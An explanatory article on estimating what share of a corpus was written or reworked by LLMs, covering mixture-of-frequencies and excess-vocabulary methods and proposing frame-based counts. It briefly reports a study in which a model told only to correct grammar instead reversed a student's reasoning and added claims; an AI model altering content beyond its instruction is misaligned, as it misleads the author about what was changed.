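# Estimating the share of LLM-modified text from frames and argument schemes instead of words

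## What the estimators count, and what a frame is

Corpus-level estimation of LLM use means working out what fraction of a large body of text (a corpus) came from large language models (LLMs), without classifying individual texts. Researchers took it up after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Some words then became far more common in certain kinds of professional writing. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) reports that the chance of a sentence containing "meticulous" rose about 35-fold in peer reviews for ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference.

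Both families of estimators count words. One fits a mixture of human and LLM word frequencies to the corpus, and the other measures how far certain words exceed the trend they followed before ChatGPT. But a good part of the worry about LLM writing is that thousands of essays, reviews and opinion pieces will come to argue from the same few considerations. Measuring that would require counting the considerations themselves, which communication scholars call frames. The same algebra can be applied to frames, but whether it works in practice is an open question, and no published study seems to have tried it.

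A text is LLM-modified if an LLM wrote it or substantially reworked it, beyond correcting spelling and grammar. The share, written α, is the fraction of units in the corpus that are LLM-modified. The unit can be a sentence or a document, and the choice matters because 10% of sentences differs from 10% of authors.

### Single texts and whole corpora

Running a detector on every text and counting the hits can give the wrong share, because detectors make mistakes. Liang and colleagues point out that OpenAI withdrew its own classifier in 2023 because of its low accuracy, and that some detectors are biased against writers of non-dominant varieties of a language. They also compared detectors with their own corpus-level estimate on mixtures of human and LLM reviews whose true share they knew. Counting the verdicts of the best competing detector gave an error of 6.2%, against 1.8% for the corpus-level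 estimate. On reviews from conferences outside the training data, the errors were 11.2% and 2.4%. Those detectors are now more than two years old, and the margin may well have shrunk.

Corpus-level estimates are useful even when detectors are fairly good. Suppose a detector flags 80% of LLM essays and 5% of human ones. Among 1,000 essays, 100 of them by an LLM, it flags 80 LLM essays and 45 human ones. A university that punished everyone flagged would be wrong 36% of the time. Estimating only the share is much easier, because the detector still makes errors but their average size is known and can be subtracted. If all 1,000 essays were human, there would be about 50 flags, and each LLM essay that replaces a human one adds 0.75 flags on average. The detector raised 125 flags, 75 more than if all the essays were human, so there must be about 100 LLM essays.

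A much weaker signal is also enough. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a word appears in 2% of human sentences and 12% of LLM sentences, and that the true LLM share is 10%. In a corpus of 10,000 sentences, 300 would contain the word, and people would have written 180 of them, so the word is worthless as evidence against an individual. But human writing alone would have produced only about 200 such sentences, and chance moves the count by only about 17 in either direction. The surplus of 100 gives an estimated share of 10%, plus or minus a little over three percentage points. This assumes that the sentences are independent and that the 2% and 12% are exactly right, and neither is true in practice. Real estimates also pool many words.

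### The mixture equation

Both calculations use the same equation:

q = (1 − α)p + αr

Here p is the frequency of some feature in human text, r its frequency in LLM text, and q its frequency in the corpus under study. In words: the corpus frequency is an average of the human and the LLM frequency, weighted by how much of each kind of text the corpus contains. In the example, 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 12% = 3%, which is 300 sentences in 10,000. Solving for the share gives

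α = (q − p) / (r − p)

Liang and colleagues use the same mixture, in different notation, for the probability of whole documents, and estimate α by maximum likelihood. The feature doesn't have to be a word for the algebra to hold. In the essay example, it was a detector's flag, with p = 5% and r = 80%.

The precision of the estimate depends heavily on the gap, r − p, in the denominator. If people and LLMs use a feature equally often, q stays the same whatever the share is, so the feature can't be used to estimate it. If the gap is small, the sampling error can be larger than the estimate itself. If the word above had appeared in 4% of LLM sentences instead of 12%, the same 10,000 sentences would have given a share of 10% plus or minus 14 points.

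The corpus frequency q comes from counting, which is trivial for words but harder for frames because a person or program has to judge which frame a text uses.

Estimating the human frequency p requires a reference corpus, meaning text of known origin. This is usually text from before ChatGPT, in the same genre as the corpus under study. Liang and colleagues, for example, trained on ICLR reviews from 2018 to 2022. Using older text assumes that people's own writing habits have not changed since.

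To estimate the LLM frequency r, researchers have to generate the text themselves. Liang and colleagues gave a model the conference's papers and reviewer instructions, and collected the reviews it generated. They advise choosing the model most similar to the one people used. This is sound advice, but it is hard to follow when nobody knows which models or prompts people used.

The equation would hold exactly if p and r were the true frequencies in the human and LLM-modified parts of this corpus. Errors can arise because both values are borrowed from other texts. For example, people who use an LLM for their writing may differ from those who don't, in which case the remaining human texts no longer resemble the older ones used to estimate p. Liang and colleagues face this problem when they find lower estimated LLM use in reviews that cite literature. They concede that the heavy users of ChatGPT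 may have been people who already seldom cited anything.

### Frame, argument scheme and stance

The standard definition of framing comes from the political scientist Robert Entman. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) writes that to frame is to select certain aspects of a situation and "make them more salient" (more noticeable, meaningful or memorable) to the audience, so as to promote a particular view of it. That view can have up to four parts: what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it morally and what to do about it. In his example, the Cold War frame in American news, the problem was civil wars abroad, the cause was communist rebels, the moral judgment was that they were guilty of atheistic aggression, and the remedy was support for the other side. A single sentence may contain several of these parts, and many contain none, which is a reason to use the document or the argument as the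 unit when counting frames.

Entman's definition is broad enough to also cover changes in wording that leave the considerations the same. In an experiment by the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky, 72% of subjects chose a disease programme when told it would save 200 of 600 people, and 22% chose the identical programme when told that 400 would die. Here, "frame" means only the consideration under which a text presents an issue, such as cost, fairness or public safety.

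*Policy Frames Codebook* (Boydstun, Card and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known general list of such considerations. The list has fourteen dimensions, including Economics, Morality and Ethics, Fairness and Equality, Health and Safety, and Political Factors and Implications, plus a fifteenth category for anything else. It was designed to fit any policy issue, so that researchers can compare framing across issues. The dimensions overlap, and a sentence can have two or more. Coders may mark as many as they find, then choose the one most likely to stick in a reader's mind as the primary frame for the whole text. *PAKT* (2024) applies a similar generic set of 15 classes to arguments instead of news stories, and also allows several frames per argument.

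An argument scheme is a recurring type of inference. *Argumentation Schemes* (Walton, Reed and Macagno, 2008) collects sixty-five of them, including argument from expert opinion, from analogy, from precedent and from sign. A hiker who sees bear tracks and concludes that a bear has passed is arguing from sign. Most schemes are defeasible, meaning that the conclusion is accepted provisionally and new evidence, such as a sighting of somebody faking the tracks, can overturn it. Each scheme therefore comes with a set of critical questions, and the argument no longer holds if its proponent cannot answer them.

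A scheme is separate from the subject matter of an argument, whereas a frame is closer to it. In *Argumentation Schemes. History, Classifications, and Computational Applications*, Macagno, Walton and Reed (2017) show how two different inferences can be drawn from one causal belief, that fever makes people breathe fast. One can reason forwards from it (he has a fever, so he must be breathing fast) or backwards (he is breathing fast, so he may have a fever).

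Stance is the conclusion a text reaches on the question, which can be for, against or neutral. The closest measure in the codebook is tone, which coders record separately from the frame. They imagine a staunch supporter and a staunch opponent of the policy and ask which would be pleased to see the article in print. Tone covers more than stance. For example, a report that a tobacco company provides local jobs counts as implicitly pro-smoking, although it reaches no conclusion about smoking.

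Frame and tone are separate. *Tracking the Development of Media Frames within and across Policy Issues* (Boydstun, Card and colleagues, 2014), which introduced the scheme, places both "We should open our doors to those in need" and "Immigrants weaken the moral fiber of our society" under the moral frame on immigration.

### Four texts on organ donation

Under an opt-out system of organ donation, everyone counts as a donor after death unless they have registered an objection. Here are four invented texts on whether a country should adopt this system.

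| Text | Stance | Frame | Scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients die every week waiting for a kidney. If everyone is a donor unless they object, more of them will live. | For | Health and Safety | Consequences |
| A transplant surgeon of thirty years' standing warns that opt-out makes patients afraid of hospitals, and that their health will suffer. We should leave the law alone. | Against | Health and Safety | Expert opinion |
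| We all pay into the health service so that it is there for whoever falls ill. Organs should work the same way: if you would take one, be ready to give one. | For | Fairness and Equality | Analogy |
| People who read official letters will opt out if they want to. People who read poorly will become donors without knowing it, and that is no way to treat them. | Against | Fairness and Equality | Consequences |

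Each stance occurs once with each frame, so a text's stance doesn't help predict its frame. The argument scheme varies too. The texts about kidneys and official letters both argue from consequences but have nothing else in common. A coder might also label all four texts Policy Description, Prescription and Evaluation, since they all assess a policy. The codebook warns that this label fits nearly everything and advises against using it as the primary frame in most cases.

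Suppose a corpus has thousands of texts of each type, and health texts gradually replace the fairness texts on both sides. A tally of stances would show an even split throughout, even though the debate would have lost half its subject matter. Entman describes something like this in the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War, when elites argued over whether to attack Iraq immediately or try sanctions first, and almost nobody raised negotiation. He adds that most frames are defined by what they leave out as well as by what they include. An omission is hard to establish in one text, because no short text mentions everything, but it is easy to establish in a corpus, because the frame becomes less frequent.

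Frame and tone are harder to separate in real debates than in the table. In the climate change debate, for example, the codebook counts a description of what climate policy costs as a signal against the policy, so an economic frame and a negative tone will often occur together. If a frame becomes more or less frequent, that may then reflect only a change in how many people are on each side.

### What a count of words leaves out

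Suppose the author of the kidney text asks an LLM to polish it and gets back: "Adopting an opt-out framework is a crucial step towards addressing the critical shortage of organs, ensuring that more patients receive life-saving transplants." Almost all the words have changed, but the stance, frame and scheme are the same. A word-based estimator would count this text towards the share, which is correct under the definition above, even though the LLM contributed nothing to the reasoning.

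To test a similar case, Liang and colleagues reduced human reviews to outlines of key points, had an LLM expand each outline into a full review, and mixed the results with ordinary human reviews in known proportions. Their estimates closely matched the true proportions. The result also shows a limit of the method, because a corpus in which people choose every point and an LLM writes it up can have the same word-based share as one in which the LLM also chooses the points.

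LLMs do supply points. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked three commercial models to revise student essays on self-driving cars written before ChatGPT. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that America was perhaps not ready. Claude Haiku, told to correct only the grammar, changed the first claim to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but still said America was not ready. This left the student's stance more or less intact but reversed the reasoning behind it. The model also added production costs to a sentence that had not mentioned them.

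A frame count would not catch every such change either. In another essay from the same study, GPT-5 mini dropped the student's objection that self-driving cars would take profit away from other parts of the economy, but kept a point about savings. A coder using the fourteen dimensions could mark both versions as Economics and record no difference.

In the reverse case, the reasons come from an LLM and the words from a person. When Abdulhai and colleagues let 55 people use an LLM while writing an essay, 28 of them generated less than 40% of their text with it, and 12 of the 55 declined to generate any. Some participants asked the model for ideas and arguments. If someone asks an LLM for the best case against opt-out donation, likes the point about official letters, and types it up in their own words, the text has an LLM's frame but a human vocabulary, so a word-based estimator can't detect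 the LLM's contribution.

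## Estimating the share by fitting a mixture of word frequencies

Liang and colleagues count how often certain words occur in human-written text and in text that an LLM wrote for the same purpose. They then look for the mixture of the two that best matches the corpus under study.

### The reference texts

The human reference corpus consists of the ICLR reviews from 2018 to 2022, about 40,000 in total. GPT-4 generated the LLM reviews and was prompted to include the usual summary, strengths and weaknesses, and closing summary. Both sets discuss similar papers in a similar format, so differences in wording should come mostly from whether a human or GPT-4 wrote them.

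For each adjective t, p(t) is the fraction of human sentences that contain t, and r(t) is the fraction of LLM sentences that do. A sentence that uses an adjective twice counts once.

### From words to a likelihood

The next step is to work out how probable a whole sentence is in each kind of text. Counting how often that exact sentence occurs won't work, because almost every sentence is new. Liang and colleagues instead treat a sentence as a checklist of adjectives, each present or absent, and multiply the probabilities:

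P(x) = [product of p(t) over the adjectives in x] × [product of 1 − p(t) over the adjectives not in x]

This is the probability of sentence x in human text. Its probability in LLM text, R(x), is the same product with r(t) in place of p(t).

Suppose the list has only two adjectives (the numbers are invented). "Meticulous" occurs in 0.1% of human sentences and 3.5% of LLM sentences, and "main" occurs in 2% and 1%, respectively. For a sentence with "meticulous" but not "main", P = 0.001 × 0.98 = 0.00098 and R = 0.035 × 0.99 = 0.03465, so the sentence is about 35 times as likely in LLM text as in human text. For a sentence with neither word, P = 0.979 and R = 0.955, which is very slight evidence of a human writer. Most sentences contain neither word, so this slight evidence adds up.

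If a fraction α of the sentences are LLM-modified, a random sentence from the corpus has probability (1 − α)P(x) + αR(x). Taking logarithms and adding up over all n sentences gives the log-likelihood of the corpus:

L(α) = Σ log[(1 − α)P(xᵢ) + αR(xᵢ)], summed over i = 1 to n

The estimate is the value of α between 0 and 1 at which L(α) is highest. Each term is the logarithm of a linear function of α, so the sum has a single peak, which a computer can find almost instantly. To get error bars, Liang and colleagues resample the corpus 30,000 times and measure how much the estimate varies.

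### The case of a single word

With only one word on the list, the likelihood gives the same answer as the mixture equation. Suppose again that a word has p = 0.001 and r = 0.035, and that it turns up in 78 of 10,000 sentences, so q = 0.0078. Then

α = (0.0078 − 0.001) / (0.035 − 0.001) = 0.0068 / 0.034 = 0.20

As a check, 8,000 human sentences would contain the word about 8 times and 2,000 LLM sentences about 70 times, which makes 78.

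The likelihood leads to the same place in a few lines of algebra. Write m for the frequency that the mixture predicts, so m = (1 − α)p + αr. A sentence with the word has probability m, and a sentence without it has probability 1 − m. If k of the n sentences contain the word, then

L = k log m + (n − k) log(1 − m)

The slope of L with respect to m is k/m − (n − k)/(1 − m), which is zero when m = k/n = q. So the best α makes the predicted frequency equal the observed one, and solving (1 − α)p + αr = q gives α = (q − p)/(r − p). If q falls outside the range between p and r, the estimate is instead 0 or 1.

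If a coder marks each text as having an economic frame or not, the maximum likelihood estimate from that one frame is the same fraction.

The sampling error in the example is about five percentage points either way because the word is rare in both human and LLM text, even though it is 35 times as common in LLM text. Reducing this error is the main reason for using many words. The likelihood also weights the words automatically. A word with a large gap relative to its human frequency moves the estimate a lot, while a word that people and LLMs use equally often has no effect, because it multiplies P(x) and R(x) by the same number.

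### What the independence assumption costs

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that adjectives occur independently of one another within human text and within LLM text. This is false for ordinary language, where "novel" and "interesting" often appear together. The likelihood also treats the sentences as independent draws, although sentences from one review share an author and a topic.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that the word in the example and a second word always occur together. The pair then carries exactly as much information as one word, so the right answer is still 20%. But the product formula counts that information twice, and the estimate falls to about 12%. It falls because counting twice adds little to the already strong evidence of LLM text from the 78 sentences with the pair, but a lot to the weak evidence of human text from the 9,922 sentences without it.

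Real adjectives are far less dependent on each other than this. Frames might be more dependent than adjectives, since the codebook's dimensions overlap. In either case, the error from assuming independence doesn't show in the formula's output, and the only way to measure it is to test the estimator on texts whose LLM-modified share is known.

### Why adjectives

Liang and colleagues tried adverbs, verbs and nouns as well, and found adjectives the most stable. They also removed technical terms, using author-supplied keywords. They measured the error for each part of speech on test mixtures with true shares from 0% to 25%. The CoRL reviews come from a robotics conference that was not used in training.

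| Words counted | Largest error, ICLR 2023 | Largest error, CoRL 2022 | Estimated share, ICLR 2024 | Estimated share, EMNLP 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | 1.7 points | 2.4 points | 10.6% | 16.9% |
| Adverbs | 5.1 points | 2.9 points | 9.1% | 11.7% |
| Verbs | 2.4 points | 4.7 points | 13.5% | 20.6% |
| Nouns | 4.8 points | 5.8 points | 12.5% | 25.5% |

The estimates for EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing, range from 11.7% to 25.5%, yet their 95% intervals extend only about half a percentage point either way. The intervals account for random sampling of sentences but not for the choice of vocabulary, which matters far more here.

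Nouns did worst on the robotics reviews, where they gave an estimated share of 5.8% for text with no LLM content. This is probably because nouns depend on the topic. Reviewers of robotics papers write about different things from reviewers of other machine-learning papers, and some of the nouns they use are ones GPT-4 also favours. Adjectives such as "commendable" and "intricate" depend much less on the topic. Liang and colleagues cite related work which found that stylistic words change most when developers fine-tune a raw model into an assistant.

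Frames are more like nouns than adjectives because their frequency depends on the topic. How often people raise cost or safety, for example, depends on what they are discussing. A frame-based estimator would therefore probably need a reference corpus that matches the topic more closely than the one the adjective method needs.

### Testing on mixtures with a known share

Liang and colleagues built their test mixtures by adding LLM reviews to human reviews from ICLR 2023, which also predates ChatGPT. The true share of LLM reviews ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of 2.5 points. They did the same with reviews from two conferences outside the training data, CoRL and NeurIPS (another large machine-learning conference). The errors of at most 1.8 and 2.4 points mentioned earlier come from these tests.

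The estimator overestimates the share when there is little LLM text and underestimates it when there is a lot. On ICLR 2023, it estimated a true share of 0% as 1.6%, 10% as 10.5%, and 25% as 23.3%. The interval around the 1.6% estimate is only 0.1 points either way, so sampling noise does not explain the error. Small shifts in how reviewers write and the false independence assumption could both contribute to it.

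Because the pattern is so regular, one can use the test results to correct the method's estimates. For example, the method later estimated a share of 6.5% for CoRL 2023. In the CoRL test mixtures, it estimated 6.8% when the true share was 5%, so 6.5% corresponds to a true share of a little under 5%. The correction is small for NeurIPS and negligible for ICLR, where the estimates lie closer to the crossover point.

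These tests are useful but lenient, because the LLM reviews in the main mixtures came from the same model and the same kind of prompt as the reference, so r was almost exactly right by construction. Liang and colleagues also ran tests closer to real use, with a different prompt, with proofread reviews and with reviews expanded from outlines.

They also repeated the test on whole reviews instead of sentences. The largest error on ICLR 2023 was again 1.7 points, although the estimates were slightly too high at every true share. They prefer sentences because few reviewers would generate an entire review, but it is encouraging that the method also works on whole reviews, since frames are easier to count in whole documents.

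### The comparison with a classifier

The best competing detector in the original paper was BERT, an older and much smaller language model, which Liang and colleagues fine-tuned on the same reviews. When the true share was 25%, BERT flagged 18.8% of the ICLR sentences and 13.8% of the NeurIPS sentences. Three other detectors were useless for estimating the share. One flagged over 99% of sentences whatever the true share was, another flagged almost none, and the third always flagged between 10% and 13%.

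The comparison puts BERT at a slight disadvantage because it uses the raw count of flags. BERT flagged 1.1% of sentences when there was no LLM text, and the 18.8% implies that it caught about 72% of LLM sentences. Using those two rates as p and r in the mixture equation removes most of the error on ICLR. For example, the estimate for a true share of 10% becomes 9.7% instead of 8.0%. The same correction works on CoRL but fails on NeurIPS, where BERT caught only about 52% of LLM sentences. There, the corrected estimate for a true share of 25% would be 18%, compared with 24.1% from the adjective method.

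The advantage of counting words is mainly that the error rates change little on unfamiliar text, and less that it is accurate on familiar text. A program that labels frames is a classifier too, so its error rates could also shift between corpora.

A classifier is still better than the word-frequency method for judging single texts. *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026) tests both on texts about Japanese research grants. The word-frequency method, which counted a text as LLM-generated if its estimated α exceeded 0.5, was right 93.2% of the time, and a BERT classifier was right 99.7% of the time.

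### Peer reviews in 2023 and 2024

The estimates for the first conferences after ChatGPT are now of historical interest, but they remain the standard example of the method.

| Venue | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 1.6% (2023) | 10.6% (2024) |
| NeurIPS | 1.9% (2022) | 9.1% (2023) |
| CoRL | 2.4% (2022) | 6.5% (2023) |
| EMNLP | no data | 16.9% (2023) |
| Nature portfolio journals | 1.0% (2022) | 1.6% (2023) |

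The column of earlier figures is a placebo test, because the true share in those years was essentially zero. The NeurIPS estimate stayed between 1.4% and 1.9% in each of the four years before it jumped to 9.1%, a pattern that a gradual change in reviewers' style would be unlikely to produce. The EMNLP estimate deserves the least confidence, because it has no such baseline and varies most with the choice of vocabulary. For the Nature journals, which needed a separately fitted model, Liang and colleagues regard the change as within the margin of error.

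The method also works on subsets if they are large enough. At ICLR 2024, the estimate was 11.3% for reviews submitted in the last three days before the deadline or later, and 8.8% for earlier ones. It was 13.3% for reviewers who never replied to the authors and 3.6% for those who replied at least four times. One would expect hurried or uninterested reviewers to rely more on ChatGPT, so these differences make the estimates somewhat more credible, although Liang and colleagues make no causal claim.

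The differences between research areas are harder to interpret. The estimated share was highest in reviews of papers on datasets and benchmarks, at 20.9%, and lowest in reviews of papers on causal reasoning, at 5.0%. Some of that difference may be real, but the estimates used the same list of human word frequencies for every area, and reviewers of benchmark papers may always have used words like "comprehensive" more often than other reviewers.

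### Scientific papers up to 2024

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, extended the method from reviews to papers. They collected 1,121,912 papers from January 2020 to September 2024, most from the preprint servers arXiv and bioRxiv and about 56,000 from 15 Nature portfolio journals. They sampled up to 2,000 papers a month from each source or field and estimated each month separately, with no smoothing between months.

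They changed two things. First, they used all words instead of only adjectives, because the parts of speech performed about equally well on papers and the full list gave narrower intervals.

The other change was to the LLM reference text. An LLM given only a paper's title will invent results, so its text is unrealistic as science writing. They instead took real paragraphs from before ChatGPT and had an LLM condense each into an outline, then write a full paragraph from the outline. They describe this as a control for content, because the new paragraph conveys almost the same material as the old one in the LLM's words.

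This clearly improves a word-based estimate, but it would make a frame-based estimate unworkable because the LLM paragraph takes its considerations from the human paragraph. The frame frequencies r and p would then be nearly equal, and the denominator of the estimate would be close to zero. Measuring a gap in frames requires reference texts in which the LLM generated the considerations itself.

For validation, they fitted the model on papers from 2020 and tested it on mixtures built from papers from January to November 2022. The gap of at least a year left time for human writing to change. The error was below 3.5 points for every field, compared with 2.4 or less in the review study.

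| Field | November 2022 | Abstracts, September 2024 | Introductions, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 2.4% | 22.5% | 19.6% |
| Electrical engineering and systems science | 2.9% | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| Nature portfolio | 3.4% | 8.9% | 9.4% |
| Mathematics | 2.5% | 7.7% | 4.1% |

These are shares of sentences, so 22.5% could mean that a fifth of authors had an LLM write the whole abstract or that nearly everyone had it write a sentence or two. The rise began about five months after ChatGPT's release and continued to the end of the data. An earlier version of the study, *Mapping the Increasing Use of LLMs in Scientific Papers* (2024), estimated the share in computer science abstracts at 17.5% in February 2024.

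As with the reviews, the method overestimates low shares and underestimates high ones, which Liang and colleagues list among its limitations. They also give a figure with the false positives subtracted, about 19% for computer science abstracts. This is probably too low, because the upward bias seen at zero is gone by the time the share reaches 20%. In the review mixtures, a true share of 22.5% was estimated at 21.1%, and subtracting the 1.6% found at zero would have made that estimate worse.

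Nobody can check these estimates against authors' real use of LLMs. When the team inspected 200 computer science papers from February 2024 by hand, only two disclosed any use of an LLM in the writing. The evidence is therefore indirect and consists of the results on artificial mixtures, the flat estimates before ChatGPT's release, and the timing of the rise.

### Later applications

The estimator is now used well beyond the group that devised it. Liang's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, extends it to consumer complaints, job postings, and press releases from companies and the United Nations. For company press releases, the validation error was below 3.3 percentage points, similar to that for scientific papers.

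*The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a study of federal research funding in the United States, applied the mixture method to grants from the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health. It used public abstracts of funded grants and confidential proposals from two large universities. The reference for human text was abstracts from 2021, and the reference for LLM text was the same abstracts rewritten by GPT-3.5. In all four datasets, the estimate was fairly stable until late 2022 and rose sharply from 2023.

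They also estimated α for each grant separately and found two clusters, one near zero and one around 10–15%. They interpret these as applicants who barely use LLMs and applicants who use them substantively. That may be right, but a mismatched reference could also produce the second cluster. Suppose a newer model uses the word from the earlier example in 0.6% of its sentences, compared with 3.5% for GPT-3.5. Text written entirely by the newer model would get an estimate of (0.006 − 0.001)/0.034, or 15%. An abstract in the second cluster might therefore contain one or two LLM sentences or be written entirely by an LLM.

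Estimates for single documents have become common. For instance, *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) estimates a separate α for each paper. Single-document estimates lose much of what made the method attractive, because a short text has few sentences over which random variation can average out.

Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, count a review or paper as LLM-aided if its estimated α exceeds 15%. By that rule, 15.5% of reviews at ICLR 2024 and 26.65% at ICLR 2025 were LLM-aided, but only 3.31% of the 2025 papers were. The original study's 10.6% for ICLR 2024 is a share of sentences, so it is not comparable with these figures, which are shares of reviews or papers. A review in which an LLM wrote a tenth of the text adds to the share of sentences but doesn't pass the 15% threshold.

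The estimates for reviews have a further problem, because Sharma and colleagues took their word frequencies from computer science abstracts and machine paraphrases of them. Reviewers praise and criticise, which abstracts rarely do, so p is probably wrong for some of the adjectives that matter most. If the error is about the same each year, the steep rise from 2024 to 2025 can still be real even though the levels are doubtful. A different method also suggests heavy use. Abdulhai and colleagues report that a commercial classifier labelled over 21% of the 75,000 reviews for ICLR 2026 as LLM-generated.

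Other recent work tries to improve the reference frequencies. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) compares one pooled set of frequencies with separate sets for each country and field. *Beyond Via* (2026) drops the assumption that there is only one kind of LLM text. It divides each word's observed frequency by the frequency predicted for it, and models the ratio as a mixture of several sources. In the notation used here, for a word w:

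q(w)/p(w) ≈ α₀ + α₁ r₁(w)/p(w) + α₂ r₂(w)/p(w) + …

Here α₀ is the human share, and α₁, α₂ and so on are the shares of different models, or of different combinations of model and prompt. This is the original mixture equation with more terms, divided through by p(w). Each word gives one equation, so finding several unknown shares requires several words. But if two models favour the same words to the same degree, adding more words will not separate their shares.

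A vocabulary of thousands of words gives more than enough equations to separate several sources, such as people and different LLMs. A list of fifteen frames gives at most fifteen equations, and fewer useful ones if people and LLMs use some frames equally often. A frame-based version could therefore separate only a few sources and might have to treat all LLMs as one source.

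## Estimating the share from excess vocabulary

The mixture method depends on LLM text that researchers generate themselves, so it can be inaccurate when authors use other models or prompts. The second family of estimators avoids this problem by using only published text. Researchers project a word's pre-ChatGPT frequency forward and measure how far the actual frequency exceeds the projection.

Early work compared the frequency of a few words from one year to the next. In *ChatGPT "contamination"*, Gray (2024) found that "intricate" became 117% more common in the scholarly literature between 2022 and 2023, "commendable" 83% and "meticulous" 59%. Twelve adjectives rose by 33.7% on average, noticeably more than a set of control words. But Gray had to choose the words in advance, and a doubling in the use of a rare word isn't enough to determine how many papers an LLM has modified.

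### Excess words

In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) searched the whole vocabulary instead. They recorded which words appeared in each of 15.1 million English-language abstracts from 2010 to 2024 in PubMed, an index of biomedical research. For 2024, they examined the 26,657 words that appeared in more than one in 10,000 abstracts in both 2023 and 2024.

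The idea comes from studies of excess mortality. Official counts of COVID-19 deaths depended on how much a country tested and how its doctors filled in death certificates, so statisticians compared all deaths with the number expected from earlier years. Kobak had worked on such a comparison across countries. Estimating excess vocabulary likewise avoids having to decide who wrote a particular abstract. But other changes in the same period can also add to the excess, just as a heatwave during the pandemic would have added to excess deaths.

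Kobak and colleagues projected each word's frequency in 2024 from its frequency f in 2021 and 2022. They left out 2023 because LLMs could already have affected it. In the notation used here, with a hat for an estimate,

p̂ = f(2022) + 2 × max[f(2022) − f(2021), 0]

If a word rose from 3.0% of abstracts in 2021 to 3.2% in 2022, its expected frequency in 2024 would be 3.6%, while a word that fell from 3.2% to 3.0% would stay at 3.0%. The estimate is conservative for falling words because it doesn't project their decline forward. But two years are little data for estimating a trend, and 2021 and 2022 were unusual years for biomedical research.

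The team looked at both the ratio of observed to expected frequency and the difference between them. The ratio picks out rare words. "Delves" was 28 times as common in 2024 as expected, and "underscores" 13.8 times. The difference picks out common words, such as "potential", which appeared in a share of abstracts 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, and "crucial", at 3.7 points higher.

In 2024, 454 words passed the team's thresholds. The previous record was 190 in 2021, during the pandemic. The team sorted all the excess words since 2013 into content words and style words, without knowing which year each word came from. The 2021 words were nearly all content words, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir". In 2024, 379 of the 454 were style words, and two-thirds of those were verbs.

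Much of the case for attributing the excess to LLMs depends on this contrast. New diseases and techniques regularly spread content words, but it is hard to think of another event that would make biomedical researchers suddenly write "showcasing". The subtraction doesn't show what caused an excess. Four COVID words together had an excess of 6.9 percentage points in 2021, which nobody would attribute to LLMs. Frames are more like content words, because events unrelated to LLMs can also change how often they appear.

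### From an excess to a lower bound

The mixture equation, q = (1 − α)p + αr, can be rearranged as

q − p = α(r − p)

The left side is the excess. Since r − p can't be greater than 1, the excess can't be greater than α. So if the expected frequency is right, the excess of 5.2 points for "potential" means LLMs processed at least 5.2% of abstracts in 2024. The true share could be far higher, because many LLM-modified abstracts don't contain "potential" and many human ones do.

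A set of marker words, which LLMs use much more often than people do, can give a higher lower bound than a single word. Kobak and colleagues counted the abstracts that contained at least one word from a set and compared that with the expected number. The excess was 13.6 percentage points for a set of 291 rarer style words and 13.4 for a set of ten common ones, including "across", "additionally" and "insights". Their lower bound for 2024 is the average, 13.5%. With about 1.5 million papers entering PubMed each year, this comes to at least 200,000 papers.

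The often-quoted figure of 10% comes from an earlier version of the study, *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (2025), whose data ended in June 2024.

Counting abstracts with at least one marker does not require assuming that words occur independently, which is an advantage over the likelihood in the mixture method. If two markers always appear together, the second adds nothing to the count.

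The bound was about 5% for papers from the United Kingdom, about 20% for papers from China and 41% for Chinese papers in computational fields. Kobak and colleagues suspected that the true overall share was closer to the highest of these bounds, because authors in those groups might do the least to disguise LLM use. They warned that native English speakers may use LLMs just as often but be better at removing the unnatural words.

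### A tighter bound

Kobak and two colleagues have since tried to estimate the share itself. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, start from the same equation, solved for the share:

α = (q − p) / (r − p)

They can count q and project p from earlier years, but r is unknown because they don't generate any LLM text. They do know that r can't exceed 1, since no word can occur in more than 100% of documents. Replacing r with 1 makes the denominator larger and the fraction smaller, so

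α ≥ (q − p) / (1 − p) ≥ q − p

Their example is the word "these", which occurred in 50% of the abstracts they studied from December 2025. The trend from 2018 to 2022 predicted 33%, so the simple excess is 17 points. The tighter bound is 0.17/0.67, or 25%.

The new bound is easier to understand through the abstracts that lack the word. A little algebra gives

1 − (q − p)/(1 − p) = (1 − q) / (1 − p)

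If people had kept writing as before, 67% of abstracts would have lacked the word "these", but only 50% did. Even if humans wrote all of the abstracts that lacked it, human writing can account for at most 50/67, or 75%, of the corpus, so LLMs account for at least 25%.

How close the bound comes to the true share depends on how many LLM-modified texts also lack the word. Substituting α(r − p) for q − p gives

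bound = α × [1 − (1 − r)/(1 − p)]

The fraction in the brackets is the proportion of LLM texts that lack the word divided by the proportion of human texts that lack it. If this fraction is zero, the bound equals the share.

Pooling makes this fraction smaller. Suppose markers occur independently, each in 5% of human texts and 20% of LLM texts, and the true share is 50%. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general.

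| Markers in the set | Human texts with at least one (p) | LLM texts with at least one (r) | Corpus (q) | Simple excess | Tighter bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 20.0% | 12.5% | 7.5 points | 7.9% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 89.3% | 64.7% | 24.6 points | 41.0% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 98.8% | 81.5% | 17.3 points | 48.4% |
| 40 | 87.1% | 100.0% | 93.6% | 6.4 points | 49.9% |

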